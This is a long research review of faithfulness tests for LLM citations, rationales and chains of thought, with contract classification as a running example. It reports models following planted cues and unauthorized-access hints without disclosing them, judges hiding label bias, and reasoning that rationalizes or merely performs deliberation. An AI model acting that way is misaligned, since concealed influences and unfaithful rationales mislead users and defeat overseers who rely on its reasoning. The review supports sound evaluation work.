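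A model that can answer from memory may still use the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it followed the edited passages anyway. Scores based on deleting one passage at a time did little to show whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. Given one answer of each kind, they identified which was which 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

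In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' legal classifications changed when the cited precedent's name was replaced. In one task, models read an excerpt from a US court decision and chose which of five statements gave the holding of a cited case. They were also instructed to name the authority they relied on. Replacing the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 21.7% of a model's choices, and none for some models, with about two dozen cases per model. The choices therefore mostly didn't depend on the name, but the models may still have relied on the excerpt's description of the precedent, which was left in place.

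Sadhu and colleagues also used ContractNLI, where they swapped the obligation the model had to check. In the twelve cases per model where the correct label differed between the two obligations, the verdict changed 50% to 67% of the time. This is weaker evidence about citations, because the swap changes the question and leaves the quoted clause alone. The models also got at least 23% of the original questions wrong, so ordinary error alone would have left many verdicts unchanged.

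### Planting the answer's words elsewhere

In a planting test, the tester leaves the cited passage in place and copies some of the answer's words into a different passage. If the model then cites that passage instead, it may be matching words rather than reporting the source it used. The published planting studies test question answering, not classification.

Wallat and colleagues made the first such measurement in December 2024. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to cite retrieved documents, answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then added a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. They treated a citation of the altered passage as post-rationalization, since the bare phrase doesn't support the answer. This happened 57% of the time when the passage was relevant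 but previously uncited, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was random.

Khan and Bhuyan reproduced the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, planting four consecutive words from each cited sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

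They also added a control without planting, which shows how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = *P*(cites passage | words planted) − *P*(cites passage | no words planted)

The table gives the results for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited.

| Dataset | Claims | Cited with planting | Cited without planting | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
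| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% | 0% | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% | 0% | 2.9% |

The control is zero here by design. Without the planted words, the input is identical to the original, and with random sampling off, the model gives the same answer, which didn't cite that passage. So subtracting the control can't explain why these rates are so much lower than 57%. The two studies used different models, prompts and planted phrases. Wallat and colleagues also focused on answers in which the original phrase reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan dropped that condition because the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted.

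When the answer already cites the planted passage for a different sentence, the raw rates are misleading without the control. Counting any citation of that passage gives a rate of 79% to 90% with planting. The rate without planting is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the answer already cited, so by this count planting lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words, the control rate was almost zero and planting raised it by 10.6 to 19.7 points.

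Passages taken from unrelated questions needed a measured control. Without planting, models cited such a passage for the claim in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

### Training that rewards only correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, the agents' attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The rewards used in training may explain why it made little difference. Each agent is rewarded when its final answer matches a reference, and one also earns credit for steps in its search. No reward depends on whether the cited passage produced the statement, so an agent isn't penalized for attaching the wrong citation to a correct answer.

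With these sample sizes, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. It would probably have detected a fall from 14% to 7%, but could easily have missed one from 14% to 11%. RAGTruth had the most claims, so smaller differences could be detected there, and one agent, R-Search, did significantly worse than the original model, by 3.0 points. Every model received the same five passages, so these results don't cover agents that run their own searches.

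### What a moved citation proves

A citation that moves to a planted passage doesn't prove that the original passage went unused. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. They acknowledge that citing it might count as following instructions, and they didn't check by hand how often that explanation applies. Wallat and colleagues likewise note that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

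Evidence from inside a model gives another reason to doubt that a cited passage was used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B with relevant and irrelevant documents, copied internal activations from one run to the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The paper concludes that a citation can come from a process that runs parallel to answering.

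If that holds for other models, planted words could redirect a citation while the answer still comes from the original passage. Abbas and colleagues' results fit this. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages in about 92% of the cases they could classify, although four planted words could move the same model's citations in Khan and Bhuyan's test. The two tests used different question sets, so their rates aren't directly comparable. A moved citation is good evidence that the citation doesn't reliably record the source, but a tester has to change the original passage to find out whether the answer depended on it.

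### From answers to labels

The percentages from the planting studies don't apply to classification. A label such as "contradicted" has no distinctive wording to plant, and planting a full quotation could change the correct answer. If a tester copies "the Recipient may retain one archival copy" into a clause on governing law, that clause now contradicts the hypothesis, so a model that quotes it is citing valid evidence.

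A model can answer a question about who played the Joker from memory, but it can't have memorized a private contract that wasn't in its training data. It can still guess the answer from what such contracts usually say, and on ContractNLI these guesses are often right.

The point about rewards does apply here, because training only on correct labels doesn't directly reward a classifier for quoting the text its label depends on. Nayakanti and colleagues saw better quotations after label-only training, but this doesn't show that the verdicts depended on those quotations.

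For a contract classifier, it is more informative to rewrite the quoted clause so that the correct label changes. Editing clause 7 to say that the recipient may *not* retain an archival copy, for example, should change the label from "contradicted" to "entailed". The tester also needs a control that rewords the clause without changing its meaning, because wording alone can change the label. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded a question about human-rights cases without changing its meaning, 14% to 23% of verdicts changed.

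## Does the stated reasoning mention what moved the label?

The stated reasoning often doesn't mention what moved the label. When a feature that should be irrelevant changes a model's answer, the share of rationales that mention the feature ranges from zero to about 90%, depending on the model, the feature and what counts as a mention. The lowest rates come from LLM judges that gave a verdict with a short reason, the setup closest to classification with an explanation.

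### How a cue test works

The tester records the model's label for an input, adds a cue, and runs the model again. In the contract example, the cue might be the note that a senior partner expects the answer "contradicted". If the label changes to the one the cue points to, the tester checks whether the rationale mentions the cue.

If the partner's note changes the label to "contradicted" for 100 of 1,000 contracts, and 30 of those 100 rationales mention the note, the disclosure rate is 30%. The other 900 contracts don't count because the note had no visible effect on their labels.

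Some labels would have changed without the partner's opinion, since even a harmless rewording can change a verdict. If a neutral note about office hours also changes 20 labels to "contradicted", then the opinion may not have caused about 20 of the 100 changes. In those cases, a rationale that doesn't mention the opinion isn't omitting a cause. If all 30 mentions fall among the other 80 cases, the true disclosure rate is 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

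A high disclosure rate applies only to the cue the tester chose. A model that always mentions the partner's note might still never mention that the contract's letterhead affected its answer.

### Planted answers in multiple-choice questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They gave models difficult reasoning tasks and added cues to the prompts, such as a positional pattern in the example answers or an answer attributed to an authority. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these cues systematically influenced the answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

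In April 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a similar test of two reasoning models. Some cues were fairly neutral, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had chosen answer A, or made-up metadata containing an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system and now had the correct answer. The planted answers included both right and wrong ones.

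When the models used a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of cues that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The disclosure rate rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the training rewarded wrong answers that matched the cue. The model learned to follow the cue more than 99% of the time, yet it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time in most test settings. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Training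 a classifier only on labels could have a similar effect if an irrelevant feature, such as a document's template, happens to predict the labels in the training data.

These were multiple-choice questions that the models could answer without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic suggests that on harder tasks a model may have to state what it relied on. Classifying a long contract might be such a task, but the study didn't test anything similar.

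Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. One cue moved the wrong answer to the first position, and it rarely led a model to switch to that answer. The other five added text, and they produced 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer.

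By this measure, the models disclosed the cue in 69.7% of cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have switched by chance, since Young counted every switch to the planted answer.

In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue 74.8% of the time, almost double the 39% that Anthropic reported. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The results also differ on which cues models disclose. DeepSeek-R1 was less likely than usual to mention unauthorized access in Anthropic's test, whereas Young's models mentioned it more than any other cue. Young's prompt explicitly instructed the model to use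 the information, so the difference may come from the wording.

Young also searched for keywords related to the cue in both the reasoning and the final answer shown to the user. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select an option, not to list its influences. Either way, a system that stores only the short final explanation loses most of the disclosures. Developers of many commercial models release only a summary of the reasoning, which could also omit them.

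### What counts as a mention

Studies disagree partly because they assess the rationales in different ways. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the cue in 74.4%. When three language models also reviewed the cases that the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

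The gap was much larger for some cues than for others.

| Cue | Cases | Keywords plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer expected by the grading program | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

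Young gives an example of how the gap arises for the professor's opinion. The model writes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the chemistry, and writes that it "also" arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as incidental.

The stricter reading is better for a reader who wants to know what moved the label. The model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The looser reading is enough for a program that only flags rationales for human review. Young had no human labels for these cases, so his results don't show how accurately each method applied its own standard.

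The method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 when the three models helped with the reading and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did it, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these changes. A small difference in disclosure between two models therefore means little unless both were measured with the same method, and even then another method might reverse it.

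### Judges that see who wrote a text

Two studies of LLM judges use a task closer to document labeling. In both, the judge read a question or story prompt and two responses, chose the better response and gave a brief reason. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges with more kinds of cue.

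Each study used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The prompt included an invented statement about each response, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the two statements and gave the judge the same pair again.

They define the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that change after the swap. In practice, they calculate it from how often the judge chooses the first response:

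verdict shift rate = *P*(chooses first | first has label A, second has B) − *P*(chooses first | first has label B, second has A)

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and the other had the 1950 label. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 42 pairs. The verdict shift rate is 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30, or 30%.

This is a net figure, so it gives a minimum for the number of changed verdicts. If 35 verdicts followed the newer date and 5 followed the older one, 40 verdicts changed but the rate is still 30%. The formula also cancels out a simple preference for one position, so a judge that always chose the first response would score zero.

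The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of reasons that mention the cue. In *The Silent Judge*, it was zero for both judges under every condition, across about 3,400 reasons. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. GPT-4o favored answers labeled as an expert's work over answers from an unknown source, a shift of 18 points, but none of its reasons mentioned the expert.

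The results below are percentages for stories in the larger study. A positive shift is toward the story labeled as newer, human-written or by an educated author. "Mentioned" is the cue acknowledgment rate.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human or AI author: shift | Human or AI author: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
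| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdict followed the date in at least 71 of 100 pairs of stories, but none of its reasons mentioned a date. The author's supposed age had smaller effects, shifting Haiku's verdicts by 29 points and GPT-4o's by 8, both toward the older author. No judge mentioned age when comparing stories.

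On the factual questions, two judges' reasons mentioned the cues much more often. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen's, with shifts of 37 and 32 points. GPT-4o and Llama had similar shifts, 30 and 37 points, but their reasons never mentioned the date. Qwen's reasons mentioned the author's education 76% of the time on factual questions but only 13% of the time on stories, so a judge that mentions a cue on one task may omit it on another.

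Labels for the author's gender had little effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points in no consistent direction. These shifts roughly show how much a rate can vary by chance with only 100 pairs. On the factual questions, labeling an answer as human rather than AI-written shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama by 6 or 7 points. Any one of those shifts could be noise, although all three favored the human label. The effects of date and education are too large to dismiss as noise.

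An acknowledgment rate of zero means that no reason for a changed verdict mentioned the cue. High rates are harder to interpret, because the measure also includes reasons for verdicts that the cue didn't change. Gemma gave 200 reasons for the 100 factual pairs with date labels, and about 92 mentioned the date. If the swap changed its verdict on 37 pairs, the other 63 account for 126 reasons, so all 92 mentions could have come from pairs where the date made no difference. Qwen did mention labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, even though they barely shifted its verdicts.

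Some cues may have been useful evidence. An answer about medicine from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't check the facts might reasonably prefer an expert's answer. But if the date or the expertise affected the label, the stated reason should include it. It is less clear why an author's education should make a story better.

The prompt format may have made the judges less likely to mention what influenced them. They were asked to give the chosen response first and then briefly explain why it was better. The explanation therefore couldn't have affected the verdict, and the instruction called for comments on the text rather than an account of every influence. Judges might disclose more if the prompt asked for the reason first or asked about outside information, but neither study tested this. All the judges are also now old models.

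A judge that checks evidence for itself can still follow a misleading cue. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges examined the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The one that had also received a false pre-screening note still marked the migration as failed. Kumar (2026) reports in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that some judging procedures reduce the influence of such cues.

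### Can a rationale be faithful without mentioning the cue?

Cue tests usually treat a rationale's failure to mention the cue as proof that it is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a model's computation is spread across its whole network, so a few sentences can't describe all of it. A rationale that omits the cue may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since the steps it does include may still have helped produce the answer.

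One study first ran the usual test on three small Llama and Gemma models, planting cues to an answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentioned them. The cues were a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares. When a cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention it. The study then examined these supposedly unfaithful chains with other methods.

One method replaces the whole chain with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the chain mattered. More than 20% of the chains passed this test in many settings, and 60% did in one. Another method alters the model's parameters so that it "unlearns" a single reasoning step, then checks whether the model gives a different answer when it answers without reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that could undergo this test contained a step that mattered.

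Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and measured *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* chains that follow the cue mentions it. When the cue was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B's score rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. They take this rise as a sign that a single chain often omits something the model could have stated.

A high score is possible even when chains rarely mention the cue. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. A reader usually sees only one rationale per classification, so the relevant figure is still 10%. The scores for metadata and black squares hardly rose with *k* in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random disclosure would have produced similar growth for every cue, but the scores would also hardly rise if each chain had a near-zero chance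 of mentioning these two cues.

Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Let *x* be the input without the cue and *x*ₕ the input with it. Let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains the model writes for each. Let *p* be the probability of the answer the cue favors.

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

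Suppose the model gives "contradicted" a probability of 0.10 without the partner's note. Adding the note but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. If the note is removed but the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it is kept, the probability is 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.45. Most of the note's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the partner.

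When the cue was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for every combination of small model and dataset. They found similar effects in several tests of two larger models, but the reasoning Qwen3 32B wrote with the metadata cue made the planted answer less likely.

These results are good evidence that a chain of thought can influence the answer even when it omits a cue, but that doesn't make such chains safe to rely on. "Incomplete" may describe them better than "unfaithful", but the lawyer needed to know that the partner's note had influenced the answer, and the chain left that out. Zaman and Srivastava accept that cue tests are useful for measuring what models report.

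Only 36% of the mentions their own detector flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of the tests on chains that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Unfaithful reasoning may be rarer in ordinary use than tests with planted cues suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for it without planting cues. In separate conversations, they asked models paired questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer should be yes and the other no.

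In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and a typical response explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased toward "no" and produced an argument to support it.

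Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the question it got wrong more often went against that lean.

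GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.84% without extended reasoning and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small reasoning allowance. A larger allowance raised the rate slightly, because the model made up grounds for answering some questions it had previously declined to answer.

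The low rates are compatible with the cue tests because the denominators differ. Anthropic's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 is a share of the answers that a cue had influenced, whereas 0.37% is a share of all question pairs, most of which may have involved no bias. The pair test also misses any influence that doesn't produce contradictory answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the names may instead affect which facts the model recalls. The model would then be reasoning from those facts rather than rationalizing an answer. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because models sometimes gave a film different release dates in the two questions, which kept the answer the same, and partly because activations recorded before the reasoning began already encoded some of the bias. They call their evidence preliminary. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that counterfactual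 experiments can find more varied cases of unfaithful reasoning, also without planted cues.

The same check works on a contract classifier. A tester can submit the hypotheses "The Recipient may keep a copy" and "The Recipient may not keep a copy" separately. If the contract settles the question, one should be labeled "entailed" and the other "contradicted". If both get the same label, each backed by a plausible quotation, the tester has found a problem that reading either rationale alone would not reveal.

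### Cues in emails and other retrieved material

Most cue tests put the cue in the user's message, but a model that searches files or reads email may encounter it in a tool's output. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in 15 open-weight reasoning models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

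Each cue revealed a user preference, such as a political leaning, and the model then answered a question where that preference might matter. The cue either summarized the preference directly or implied it through raw material, such as an email chain. Each version appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, with the same wording in both places. An LLM judge then checked whether the reasoning stated an intention to adapt the answer to the preference, a stricter standard than mentioning the preference.

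All 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Moving the cue from the user message to a tool result lowered the rate by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, the smallest and largest drops. A second judge from another developer gave higher disclosure rates for every model but found the same main differences.

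Gema and colleagues also report how often a model silently follows the cue:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning discloses this in 60% of those cases, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Some answers will match the cue's preference by coincidence, so this figure can include answers the cue didn't influence. Coincidence is a weaker explanation for the difference between user messages and tool results, because the cue had the same wording in both.

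Asking models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results for seven of the 15 models. For Qwen3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because silent adoption rose for cues in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

The tasks asked for opinions rather than labels with a correct answer, so the rates may not carry over to contracts. But the direction of the result matters for testing a classifier that retrieves its own documents. If the partner's opinion would normally be in an email thread, a test that puts it in the prompt may overestimate how often the rationale will mention it.

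## Is the label settled before the reasoning is written?

On easy questions, the label is often settled before the model writes any reasoning. Researchers can frequently read the answer from the model's internal activations at that point, and removing the reasoning seldom changes it. On questions that take several steps, the model settles more of its answer while writing. Even when the model favors a label early, that label can still change, so the later text may matter.

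Cue tests check whether a rationale mentions an outside influence. The experiments below check whether the rationale itself influenced the label.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Several of the usual tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

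The truncation test cuts the chain off after each sentence and has the model answer from what remains. In the contract example, the rationale has three sentences: clause 6 sets a duty to destroy, clause 7 makes an exception, so there is no duty to destroy every copy. If the model answers "contradicted" before seeing any of these sentences, the rationale didn't change its label. If it answers "entailed" after the first sentence and "contradicted" after the second, the sentence about clause 7 changed the label.

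The corruption test puts a mistake into one sentence of the chain of thought and lets the model continue. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of people own at least four. When the chain gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the answer options, and the model chose 4.67%.

The table shows five of the eight tests. The two "changed" columns give roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over every place where the chain was cut or altered.

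| Test | Changed, chain cut | Changed, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three science tests, but more than 60% of the time on algebra. On the logic test, it changed many answers with little effect on accuracy, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

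Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a chain of thought helps for reasons unrelated to its content. Replacing the chain with a long row of dots gave the model extra tokens to compute with, but accuracy didn't rise. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact phrasing. Later tests, including the one by Zaman and Srivastava, use dots mainly to remove the reasoning.

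Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Larger models also changed their answers less often on addition problems, and easier sums led to fewer changes.

These experiments test how changing the text affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to see the model's internal process. A probe gives a partial view of that process.

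### Reading the answer before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no classification, using five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

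Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the model's activations at the final colon, the last token before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Run the model on 500 training questions, recording the activations at the colon and the answer the model eventually gives.
2. Average the activations for the questions it answered "yes", then for those it answered "no".
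3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the model's activations that points from "no" toward "yes":

   **w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no)

4. For a new question, measure how closely the activations at the colon align with **w**. Closer alignment predicts "yes".

They scored the probes by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They built a probe for each layer of the model and reported the one with the best AUC on the test questions, which probably inflates the scores a little.

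They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with dots. In a separate test, they had GPT-5 edit the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain from reasoning, which is an average.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by false reasoning |
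|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgments | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms and social judgments, the probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly before the model had written anything. The probe was probably doing more than detecting the correct answer, because Qwen2.5 1.5B scored only 67.2% on anachronisms, yet its probe had an AUC of 0.988. The probe must therefore have predicted many of the model's mistakes too.

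The logical deduction results are harder to interpret. The low AUC and the large accuracy gain suggest that the answer forms during the reasoning. But replacing the reasoning with dots changed none of the tested answers for two of the Qwen models. The test covered only answers the models had got right, which may have favored easier questions. The model could also have worked out the answer in the few tokens between the colon and its reply, after the point where the probe reads.

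### Pushing the model toward the other answer

A probe can detect something that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Cox and colleagues *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the probe direction to its activations at every token after the prompt:

**x**′ = **x** + α**w**

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". They increased the strength in steps up to 20, stopping earlier if the output became unreadable. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so they also tried random directions of the same length at right angles to **w**. With two possible answers, a model that is only guessing will change its answer about half the time, and the rate of changed answers under random pushes generally leveled off near that point.

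The probe direction changed more answers than the random directions did for every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, mainly because the random directions changed fewer of their answers.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning went wrong in two main ways. In *confabulation*, the reasoning includes a false premise that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then classified a sentence about him as plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

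In the contract example, a confabulated rationale might misstate clause 7 as forbidding copies. A non-entailed rationale might describe clause 7 correctly and still end with the label "entailed". A reader who checks only whether the label follows from the rationale would catch the non-entailed rationale but miss the confabulated one.

GPT-5 mini classified a sample of 200 steered reasoning outputs and found both confabulation and non-entailment in 108, confabulation alone in 47 and non-entailment alone in 40. When it classified the same sample again, 81.5% of its labels matched. This measures only consistency, so the labels could still be wrong.

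Cox and colleagues argue that when the written reasoning does not entail the answer, the model has bypassed that reasoning. But they also steered the tokens that stated the answer, so the steering may have pushed the model directly toward "yes" or "no" at the end. Stopping the steering before the answer would distinguish the two explanations, but they leave that test to future work.

All five models were small and had no special training in reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning prompted from such models faces the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of their output, and contrasts them with reasoning models. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC exceeded 0.9 for anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other three tasks. Even for anachronisms, steering changed hardly any more answers than random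 pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that this model settles most answers during its reasoning, though the steering method may not work well on it.

### Where the answer settles in a long chain

A reasoning model may write for pages, so its answer can settle long after the first token but well before the end. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B through their chains of thought on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

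They predicted the final answer from the same partial chain in three ways. A probe combined activations from all the tokens so far, because probes that used a single token performed near chance. In *forced answering*, they stopped the model and made it choose an option. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor became more accurate as the chain grew, with a score near zero meaning that both improved at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so a fair amount of its reasoning looked performative even on the harder GPQA-Diamond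 questions.

When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout. On the same kind of question, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on their answers later.

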